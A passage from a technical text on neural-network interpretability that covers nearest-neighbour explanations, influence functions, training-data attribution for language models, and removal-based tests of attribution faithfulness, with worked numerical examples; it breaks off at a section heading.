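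The method can also fail to highlight any words. If a review praises a film in four different ways, removing any one word has little effect on the neighbours because the other three phrases still support the prediction. The saturated function $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ has the same problem. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses important words somewhat more often than the alternatives do.

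### Finding what the neighbours have in common

Wallace and colleagues got useful word scores from the neighbours, but they found that the retrieved examples weren't interpretable to people, either for film reviews or for SNLI. Rajani and colleagues had more success on SNLI with a BERT model trained on a sample of 1,666 examples. In one case, the premise described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis was that his feet weren't touching the ground. The model wrongly predicted "contradiction". The four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours.

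A pattern like this needs testing, because SNLI's premises are image captions, which often mention colours, and four random contradictions might have mentioned them too. Rajani and colleagues checked the pattern with LIME, which gave the colour words high scores for this prediction. They present individual cases, so it isn't clear how often a person can recognise a pattern in the neighbours.

The search also revealed a side effect of an attempted fix. Rajani and colleagues added training examples that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. The model then classified the jumping man example correctly, but it began to associate "not" with contradiction. For a new error of this kind, the nearest examples were pairs with "not" in the hypothesis, mostly labelled as contradictions. "Not" was more common in the enlarged training set, and accuracy on entailment examples with a negation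 fell by 10 per cent.

Finding wrong labels is an easier task, because the reader doesn't have to work out why the examples are similar. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the 1,666 examples. They flagged a training example if it was the nearest neighbour of a validation example and its label differed from the model's prediction for that validation example. Of the flagged examples, 84 per cent were mislabelled, and the method found 73 per cent of all the wrong labels.

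Barceló and colleagues argue that neighbours are often impractical as explanations when each example has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which ones matter. For classifiers that predict from a vote among neighbours, they look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. In one example, a classifier that used the single nearest neighbour correctly labelled a handwritten 4, but changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels turned the prediction into a 9.

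The choice of distance also affects how hard such a change is to find. Barceló and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm exists for Euclidean distance with a fixed $k$. With the sum of absolute differences, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This approach is less directly useful when the search compares a network's internal representations, because the smallest change would then be to activations, which a person can't read the way they read pixels or words.

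### When the output depends on the retrieved examples

Chen and Shah describe nearest neighbours as showing which training examples drive a prediction. This is true for a classifier that predicts by a vote among its neighbours, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does. An ordinary network doesn't look up training examples when it predicts, so whether the neighbours influenced its prediction has to be tested separately.

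Khandelwal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour language model does use retrieved examples to produce its output. Its store pairs the representation of each training context, $k_i$, with the token that came next, $v_i$. For a new context $x$ with representation $f(x)$, the model retrieves a set $\mathcal N$ of neighbours and gives each possible next token $y$ a probability that depends on their distances $d$:

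$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in\mathcal N}\mathbb 1[v_i=y]\;e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the stored token is $y$ and 0 otherwise. The model then mixes these probabilities with those of the ordinary language model:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the context is "Dickens wrote" and the search returns three entries at distances 1, 2 and 3. The two closest continue with "Oliver" and the third with "Bleak". The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so "Oliver" gets a neighbour probability of 0.91. If the language model alone gives it 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the final probability is

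$$0.25\times0.91+0.75\times0.2=0.38$$

The neighbours contribute 0.23 of this, about 60 per cent, and the closest entry alone contributes 0.17. These shares are exact, but they don't measure the effect of deleting an entry. Without the closest one, the other two would receive larger shares, and the probability of "Oliver" would fall by only 0.04. The same thing happened with the attention weights in the three-word example. In a real store, the next-closest entry would also replace the deleted one. Deleting an entry doesn't undo whatever the language model learned from that text in training.

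On Wikipedia text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, and the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.25. A model trained on Wikipedia but tested on books did best with a $\lambda$ of 0.65, which gave more weight to a store of book text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval typically helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicated training text.

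A system can also use neighbours for only some of its predictions. Rajani and colleagues use the prediction from BERT or RoBERTa when the model's highest class probability is above a threshold, and otherwise use a distance-weighted vote among neighbours. The thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.96, depending on the model and dataset. On a set of deliberately difficult inference examples, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 44.4 to 47.9 per cent. An analyst has to know which method produced a prediction, because neighbours shown with a confident prediction are only a comparison and were not used to make it.

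*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a language model that activates a small number of learned prototypes for each context. PRISM splits the logit of every candidate token into contributions from those prototypes and a remainder, and retrieves training contexts associated with each prototype. For a children's story, for example, the contexts retrieved for one active prototype involved care and love, effort, and creativity. The contributions are part of the logit by construction. The retrieved contexts suggest what a prototype represents, so the reader still has to test that interpretation.

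## Testing whether neighbours account for the prediction

A reader who sees a film review beside its nearest training example may take the example as evidence that the network represents the two reviews similarly, that the example has the predicted label, and that training on the example produced the prediction. The search establishes the similarity, at least for the chosen layer and distance measure, and anyone can check the label. But neither the distance nor the label shows whether training on the example influenced the prediction.

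### An identical neighbour with almost no influence

A model with a single weight is enough to separate similarity from influence. Suppose least squares fits $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (10, 20):

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{1+200}{1+100}\approx 1.99$$

| Training data | Prediction at $x=1$ |
|---|---|
| Both points | 1.99 |
| Without (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| Without (10, 20) | 1.00 |

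The nearest training example to $x=1$ is (1, 1), which has the same input, but its label is far from the prediction. Removing it changes the prediction by only 0.01, while removing the distant point changes it by 0.99. The distant point matters more because a small change in $w$ moves the prediction at $x=10$ ten times as far as at $x=1$. Choosing a different layer or distance measure wouldn't change the nearest example, because identical inputs have identical representations at every layer.

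A large network can fit individual examples more closely than this model can, so near neighbours may matter more to its predictions, but that needs to be measured.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining once per example is easy with two points and hopeless with millions. Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to the weights and $g_{\text{test}}$ the same gradient for the prediction under study. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing example $i$ from $n$ training examples changes the test loss by roughly

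$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Removing a training example removes its gradient $g_i$ from the training objective's gradient. The weights then shift by an amount proportional to $H^{-1}g_i$, and the dot product of that shift with $g_{\text{test}}$ gives the change in test loss. A positive change means that the loss is higher without the example, so the example helped.

To estimate the change in the prediction itself, the analyst replaces $g_{\text{test}}$ with the gradient of the prediction. In the regression this gives +0.0098 for removing (1, 1), which is almost exactly right, and −0.0098 for removing (10, 20), which is wrong by a factor of 100. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same after the removal, but (10, 20) supplies 100 of the 101 units of curvature. An influence estimate describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, and even in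 the simplest model this can be far from the effect of deleting the example. With thousands of examples, a single one rarely supplies so much of the curvature.

In larger models, influence functions tend to return the same few outliers and mislabelled examples for many different inputs. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for this by dividing the influence by the size of the example's effect on the whole model. One version divides by the size of the change in the weights:

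$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}$$

Barshan and colleagues retrieved the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different examples, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence, which divides an example's influence on the prediction by its overall effect on the model, returned about 26,430 different examples, with an average probability of 0.93. Barshan and colleagues accept that the outliers influence functions tend to return are useful to a developer looking for faults, but consider them unsatisfying for an end user. The relative score measures how far an example's effect is concentrated on this prediction, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing the example.

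### Three tests of relevance metrics

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared fourteen relevance metrics, the functions that rank training examples for a given prediction. The experiments used logistic regression and mostly small networks on image, text and tabular data, with ten runs of 500 test inputs each.

Their randomisation test compares a trained network's ranking of training examples with a random network's, as the earlier test did for gradient maps. The rank correlation should be near zero. The identical-class test counts how often the top-ranked example carries the predicted label. For the identical-subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input.

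| Relevance metric | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers concatenated | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
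| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Metrics on raw inputs fail the randomisation test because they never use the network. Metrics on concatenated layers failed because of their results on particular datasets. On handwritten digits, the cosine ranking from a trained network had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from a random one, probably because random layers roughly preserve which inputs are close together. Last-layer cosine similarity passed overall, but the correlation between the trained and random rankings was still 0.24 on the digits and 0.60 on Segment, a small tabular dataset. An analyst should run this test on the network in question rather than rely on the published result.

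Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, but its near-perfect class score is partly built in. In a linear classifier, the gradient combines the input $x$ with the residual $r$, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. The cosine then splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

Suppose a two-class model gives an example a 0.9 probability of being negative. The example's residual is (−0.1, 0.1) if its label is "negative" and (0.9, −0.9) if its label is "positive". The residuals of two examples point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. If all the inputs have positive cosine similarity with one another, an example with the other label scores below zero and can't rank first.

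The gradient for the test input uses the predicted label, so the search finds examples that agree with the prediction even when it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the logistic regression was right only 35 per cent of the time, but the top example under gradient cosine had the predicted label every time. That agreement is not evidence that the training data support the prediction. The subclass score of 0.753 is more informative, because the model never received the subclass labels.

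Gradient cosine also depends on how the network is parameterized. Kim lists finding influential training examples as one use of weight gradients, which can change even when the network's function doesn't. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1) and two training gradients are (1, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1). Their cosines with the test gradient are 0.32 and 0.39. If rescaling the weights multiplies the first entry of every gradient by 10 and has a negligible effect on the rest, the cosines become 0.99 and −0.94, and the ranking reverses. The exact influence formula avoids this problem because the Hessian also changes, which cancels the effect of the rescaling.

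### Why a low class score does not refute an influence estimate

Influence functions scored only 0.372 on the identical-class test. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked first for many test images regardless of class. They designed the class tests to measure plausibility. If a training picture of a dog is given as the reason for classifying a picture as a cat, the explanation seems implausible, and users may stop trusting the model.

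But an influence estimate predicts what would happen after retraining, so a mismatched label doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. In the regression, the influential point has an output of 20 and looks nothing like the query. In a classifier, training on a photograph of a dog on a sofa may make the network rely less on sofas and more on whiskers to identify cats, which raises the probability of "cat" for a cat in a garden.

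Barshan and colleagues retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits after removing the most helpful example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples selected by influence functions changed the weights and the training loss about ten times as much as removing those selected by relative influence. So the outliers that influence functions selected had a large effect, at least in a simple model, although the experiment measured their effect on the whole model and not on the prediction for each test image.

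### Fragile estimates in deep networks

The evidence from deeper networks is less favourable. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) started with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers. It was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. They had retrained from the finished weights instead of from scratch, which should have made the estimates look more accurate. The accuracy of the estimates also varied a lot between test inputs.

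Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- Retraining from a random start can lead to a different solution from the one that continued training would reach.
- Analysts add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which in effect keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
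- Most networks stop training before they reach an optimum, so part of the effect of retraining is just the effect of training for longer.

The other two parts were the linear approximation, which caused the error in the regression, and the approximate solution of the equations. Both were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of what would happen if someone removed an example but kept the weights and the model's other predictions close to what they were. This can help find mislabelled data, but it doesn't tell a data owner whether the model would have made the same prediction if it had never trained on their work. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates the same quantity for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still describes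 the original influence function formula as undefined for modern networks, which have no unique optimum.

The explanation may be incomplete. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and consider the cause of the fragility still unclear. Slightly altering the test image alone can also reorder the training examples, because it changes $g_{\text{test}}$ in the influence formula while the other terms stay the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* shows for a simple network that this sensitivity increases with the number of input values.

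### Removing examples and retraining

The direct test is to remove the nearest neighbours from the training set, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes. The analyst should remove the neighbours together, because the network may have learned the same thing from several similar reviews.

The control for removing the fifty neighbours should be removing fifty random reviews with the same label, because deleting any fifty negative reviews makes "negative" rarer in the training data and may lower its probability. Training also depends on chance, so each version needs several runs with different random starts. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the effects they measured by retraining were noisy. If the probability falls no further without the neighbours than without the random reviews, the experiment gives no reason to credit the neighbours with the prediction,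 however similar they are to the input.

### What a neighbour leaves out

Even if a neighbour is influential, that doesn't show which shared feature made it close, or whether the later layers used that feature. Suppose a layer represents a review by two numbers, one for its length and one for how much it praises the film. The next layer ignores the length and predicts "positive" if the praise number is above 0.5.

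| Review | Representation | Distance from the new review | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New review | (5, 1) | – | positive |
| Training review A | (5, 0) | 1.0 | negative |
| Training review B | (9, 1.1) | 4.0 | positive |

Review A is the nearest neighbour because it is the same length as the new review, but the rest of the network treats the new review almost exactly like B. The analyst can test this by shortening the new review. If its neighbours change but its logit doesn't, length made the neighbours close without affecting the prediction.

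Reading the neighbours may not reveal what they have in common. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the nearest training documents for language models trained to follow instructions. Some neighbourhoods contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date, which are unrelated topics. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that these methods group documents by the kind of response the model should give.

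Predicting directly from neighbours doesn't guarantee robustness: such classifiers resist some attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

### Tracing the output of a language model

There are three common ways to look for the training text behind a language model's output. Text matching, usually with the BM25 formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the output and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search finds nearest neighbours using representations from either the model itself or a separate embedding model. Gradient-based attribution uses influence functions or simpler comparisons of gradients.

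Text matching and separate embedding models would fail the randomisation test because they don't use the model they are supposed to explain. They can still find the right document if only one document contains the relevant fact.

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on seven models. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. They also tested whether the scores from one method could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for text matching and embeddings. The methods therefore aren't interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't show which of them is right.

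Benchmarks with known sources have produced conflicting results. In *DATE-LM* (2025), gradient-based attribution consistently beat BM25 and representation similarity at finding the sources of facts. The paper attributes BM25's earlier successes to questions that shared words with the right documents.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied one property of the training data at a time. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on documents containing invented facts, such as the constant output of a new function, so that only those documents could be the source. TRAK, a gradient-based method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each function appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when each appeared in fifty. EK-FAC, another gradient-based method, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25 did well throughout, helped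 by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

Representation similarity, the method closest to the neighbour searches in the previous section, did badly in every setting. It used only the final-layer vector at each document's last token. That vector mainly serves to predict what comes next, so it may retain little about a fact stated earlier. A store with one vector per token, like the one in the nearest-neighbour language model, might do better.

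Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to two details. First, the gradient of the usual training loss for a token contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.99 this factor is a fiftieth of its value at 0.5, so the best-learned tokens contribute least. This also helps explain why influence functions give high scores to outliers, which have low probabilities. Second, the usual score averages over the whole document, which dilutes the few tokens that state the fact.

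Removing the factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found from 1 to 100 per cent in one case, and by 35 to 72 percentage points on average for six methods. A retraining test on a separate benchmark supported the change to the loss. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy on the facts in question by 8 per cent with the original loss and by 40 per cent with the corrected one. Selecting the top tokens made little further difference in this test.

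All of these experiments trace short facts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues traced whole generated sentences in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), using small models they had trained from scratch. Their method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model more likely to produce the sentence and another copy less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. To evaluate a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top passages and measured the percentage change in the sentence's probability.

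| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literary texts, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 104.4 |
| Embedding search | 43.5 | 14.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar (gradient-based) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 470.7 |

BM25 beat embedding search on encyclopedia text, where names and facts recur word for word, but lost to it on literary texts, which often resemble each other in style. The measure somewhat favours DABGO because, like DABGO, it relies on a few training steps and counts changes in either direction. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the selected passages. Removing those selected by DABGO increased the loss most, but this test covered only four generated texts.

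### Undisclosed training data and the cost of searching

All these methods need the training data, which the developers of most leading commercial models don't publish. An outsider can search the public web for a passage that resembles the output, but the search can't show whether the model trained on such a passage or invented the text.

Researchers supply the training data themselves so that they know the source of each answer. *DataDignity* (2026), for example, further trains existing models on fabricated articles and then looks for the article behind each answer. This tests attribution only for text added at the end of training. A fact that appeared in thousands of documents during the original training may be much harder to trace.

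Computing requirements also limit what an analyst can do. Text matching needs only word counts, while embedding search needs one forward pass per document and gradient methods need a backward pass as well. An uncompressed gradient has one number per trained weight, which comes to about 16 gigabytes per document if all the weights of a 4-billion-weight model are included. To limit computing requirements, Schoenegger and Roth studied only models of at most 8 billion weights, and only a small set of weights added to them. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 GPU-hours. DABGO doesn't store gradients, but it has to run the whole training set through both altered copies of the model for every sentence it explains.

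Ranking candidate documents with gradients takes less compute if a faster search narrows them down first. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a filter from the same family as the final method, because an embedding search could discard the documents that the gradients would rank highest.

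## Comparing explanations by removing inputs and planting known causes

An analyst can test an attribution or an attention map by removing parts of the input and running the same model again, which is faster than removing training examples and retraining. If the highlighted words mattered, the output should change without them.

### The removal procedure and its measures

The analyst ranks the inputs by their importance scores, deletes either the highest-ranked ones or everything except them, and records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. Deleting can mean cutting a word out of the text or replacing a pixel or word vector with a baseline value. This procedure changes the network's input, unlike the earlier experiments, which changed one step inside the network by setting attention weights to zero.

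Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class and $R$ the set of inputs that the explanation selects. Two common measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text explanations:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)$$

Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the selected words, and $x_R$ contains only those words. High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words lowers the score substantially. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low value means that the selected words alone nearly preserve the score.

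Infidelity uses the sizes of the attribution scores $\phi$ as well as their order. For a change $I$ to the input, it compares the drop in output that the scores predict with the actual drop:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

If the scores predict a drop of 0.3 and the output falls by 0.1, the squared error is 0.04. Infidelity is the average of these errors over many changes to the input.

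Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many inputs the analyst selects, but deletion and insertion curves don't require choosing a single number. A deletion curve starts with the full input and plots the model's score as the analyst removes inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts with an empty or blurred input and plots the score as the analyst restores the inputs in the same order. A good ranking should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so analysts usually report the area under each.

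These numbers mean little without random rankings for comparison, because deleting almost any large part of an input can damage a prediction. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) demonstrates this with the reasoning steps that language models write before they answer. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights on commonsense questions, the selected steps had a nearly perfect comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random selections of the same size only 19 per cent of the time. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the raw score and the comparison with random steps led to different conclusions in 44 per cent of cases, and the raw score was nearly always the more favourable.

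### When the measures disagree

Suppose an explanation lists only $x_1$ as important for each of the two functions below. Both functions output 1 at (1, 1), and we delete an input by setting it to 0.

| Function | Output without $x_1$ | Comprehensiveness | Output with only $x_1$ | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ | 1 | 0 (worst) | 1 | 0 (best) |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 (best) | 0 | 1 (worst) |

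In the first function, whose gradients at this point are zero, $x_1$ is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary, because $x_2$ can replace it. In the second, $x_1$ is necessary but isn't enough. Both measures are correct, but they measure different properties, and "important" could mean either.

Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst makes to the inputs. For the first function, gradient times input gives both inputs a score of 0, and integrated gradients gives both 0.5. If the analyst removes one input at a time, the output never changes, so gradient times input has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 0.25. If the analyst removes $x_1$, $x_2$ and both together equally often, integrated gradients does better, with an infidelity of 0.17 against 0.33 for gradient times input.

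Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict on a single prediction. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent, and its scores are expressed as probabilities.

| Features present | Probability |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 |
| All except 1 | 0.40 |
| All except 2 | 0.85 |
| All except 3 | 0.90 |
| All except 4 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
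| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| Any one feature, or none | 0 |

They then compare three explanations, each selecting its two highest-scoring features. Infidelity here is computed by removing one feature at a time. The last two columns, which aren't part of the proof, give the average height of the deletion and insertion curves for the same explanations.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
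|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.34** | 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 | 0.42 | **0.46** |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first, and the two curves rank the explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation is right about the effect of removing each feature alone, but features 1 and 2 are nearly useless without the others. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone barely changes the model's probability, but removing both lowers it sharply. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its probability. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur in trained networks.

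### Choosing a measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single correct measure can settle the conflict, because a list of highlighted features has no definite meaning by itself. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. They propose that the analyst first decide what the explanation means in a given use, then which alternative inputs are relevant to that meaning, and finally how to combine the results. The analyst should justify each choice by the explanation's form, the rules it has to satisfy and its purpose.

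Shanklin and colleagues apply this to American credit-denial notices, using a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between an applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among groups of features. The groups with the largest shares become the stated reasons for denial. Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to choose a reference who only just qualified, because the notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved, the official guidance includes a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger applicant.

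Dividing up joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score but add nothing separately. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

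Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the min function. Shanklin and colleagues leave the treatment of joint effects open, so their proposal narrows the choice of measure but does not always settle it. It does prevent an analyst from picking whichever measure favours a preferred method and calling the result faithfulness.

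### Retraining and more natural replacements

Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Deleting most of a review may leave just "gorgeous seductive", and blacking out part of a photograph adds artificial edges. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual input.

In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the analyst removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this test.

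But because ROAR retrains the network, it no longer tests the model that produced the explanation. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data and the original network uses only $x_1$. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. When the analyst removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new network uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the faithful attribution looks worthless. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contained information about the class that the remaining ones lack. That is useful to know about a dataset, but it doesn't show what a particular network relied on. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

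The replacement value can skew ROAR's results too. If the highlighted pixels form the outline of a dog, painting them all grey leaves a grey dog, and the new network can learn to recognise the shape. Poolpol and colleagues report that later work found this kind of fixed replacement could distort the results, which led to ROAD, a 2022 method that uses replacements closer to natural images. One such replacement fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, so that the edge of the removed area is harder to see. No replacement is completely neutral, though. Replacing a tumour with a smooth patch of skin, for example, gives the network evidence that the skin is healthy.

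Poolpol and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement matters in breast MRI. They trained a transformer to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. They replaced image patches with extreme black or white values outside the range of the test scans, or with the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

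| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods are almost indistinguishable from random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps all clearly beat random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation with black patches to the unnatural images. Their claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement is less clear. The same two methods are best in every column, and although their order changes, the differences between them are well within the statistical uncertainty.

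Their comparison of gradients with attention is more informative. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 with attention masking, well behind Grad-CAM. But attention gives one map for all classes, while Grad-CAM explains the class that the test measures. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475. So part of the advantage of gradient methods in such tests comes from explaining the tested class, not from better describing how the network used the image. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the scans. That doesn't invalidate the test, since an explanation should be faithful even to a poor model, but the rankings may not hold for a better one.

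### Networks built to have known causes

In all these tests, the analyst has to infer from the model's behaviour which inputs mattered. If someone builds the model to rely on known inputs, the analyst can compare an attribution with those inputs directly.

A network trained on data with planted causes may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose label depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have scored lower for leaving the centre blank. Zhang and colleagues therefore set every weight by hand.

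Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It first detects the colours and then counts them. To detect the orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, three small groups of units each output 1 if one of the values matches. The next unit adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU:

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_{0}(b)-2\big)$$

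Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Further layers count the detected pixels to produce one logit per colour. Each pixel of the chosen colour increases that class's logit and so raises its probability, while each pixel of another class's colour lowers that probability through the softmax. The background has no effect, so the correct value and sign are known for every pixel in the map.

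Zhang and colleagues scored each map by F1, which combines the share of the map that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the map covers. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the background colour, a dark grey of (20, 20, 20).
- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the test ignored signs.
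- LIME scores patches of an image instead of single pixels, and whether it passed depended on the program that divided the image into patches.
- Grad-CAM passed as a way to find evidence for a class, although enlarging its coarse map blurred the result.

The result for integrated gradients is less encouraging than it looks, because using the background colour as the baseline automatically gives every background pixel a score of zero. Much of the correct answer is therefore built into the baseline, and an ordinary photograph has no single background colour to use. The test still shows that a slightly wrong baseline can make a sound method fail.

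Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the removal tests. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another in which such colours change the output unpredictably, as unfamiliar inputs might in a trained network. They then ranked the attribution methods by each removal test and by the known answer. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the known answer. Sensitivity-N removes groups of $N$ inputs and compares the change in output with the sum of those inputs' attribution scores.

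| Removal test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion became useless for identifying the best method. But it agreed only moderately with the known answer even when the network ignored unnatural inputs, so those inputs are only part of the problem.

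### Planted shortcuts

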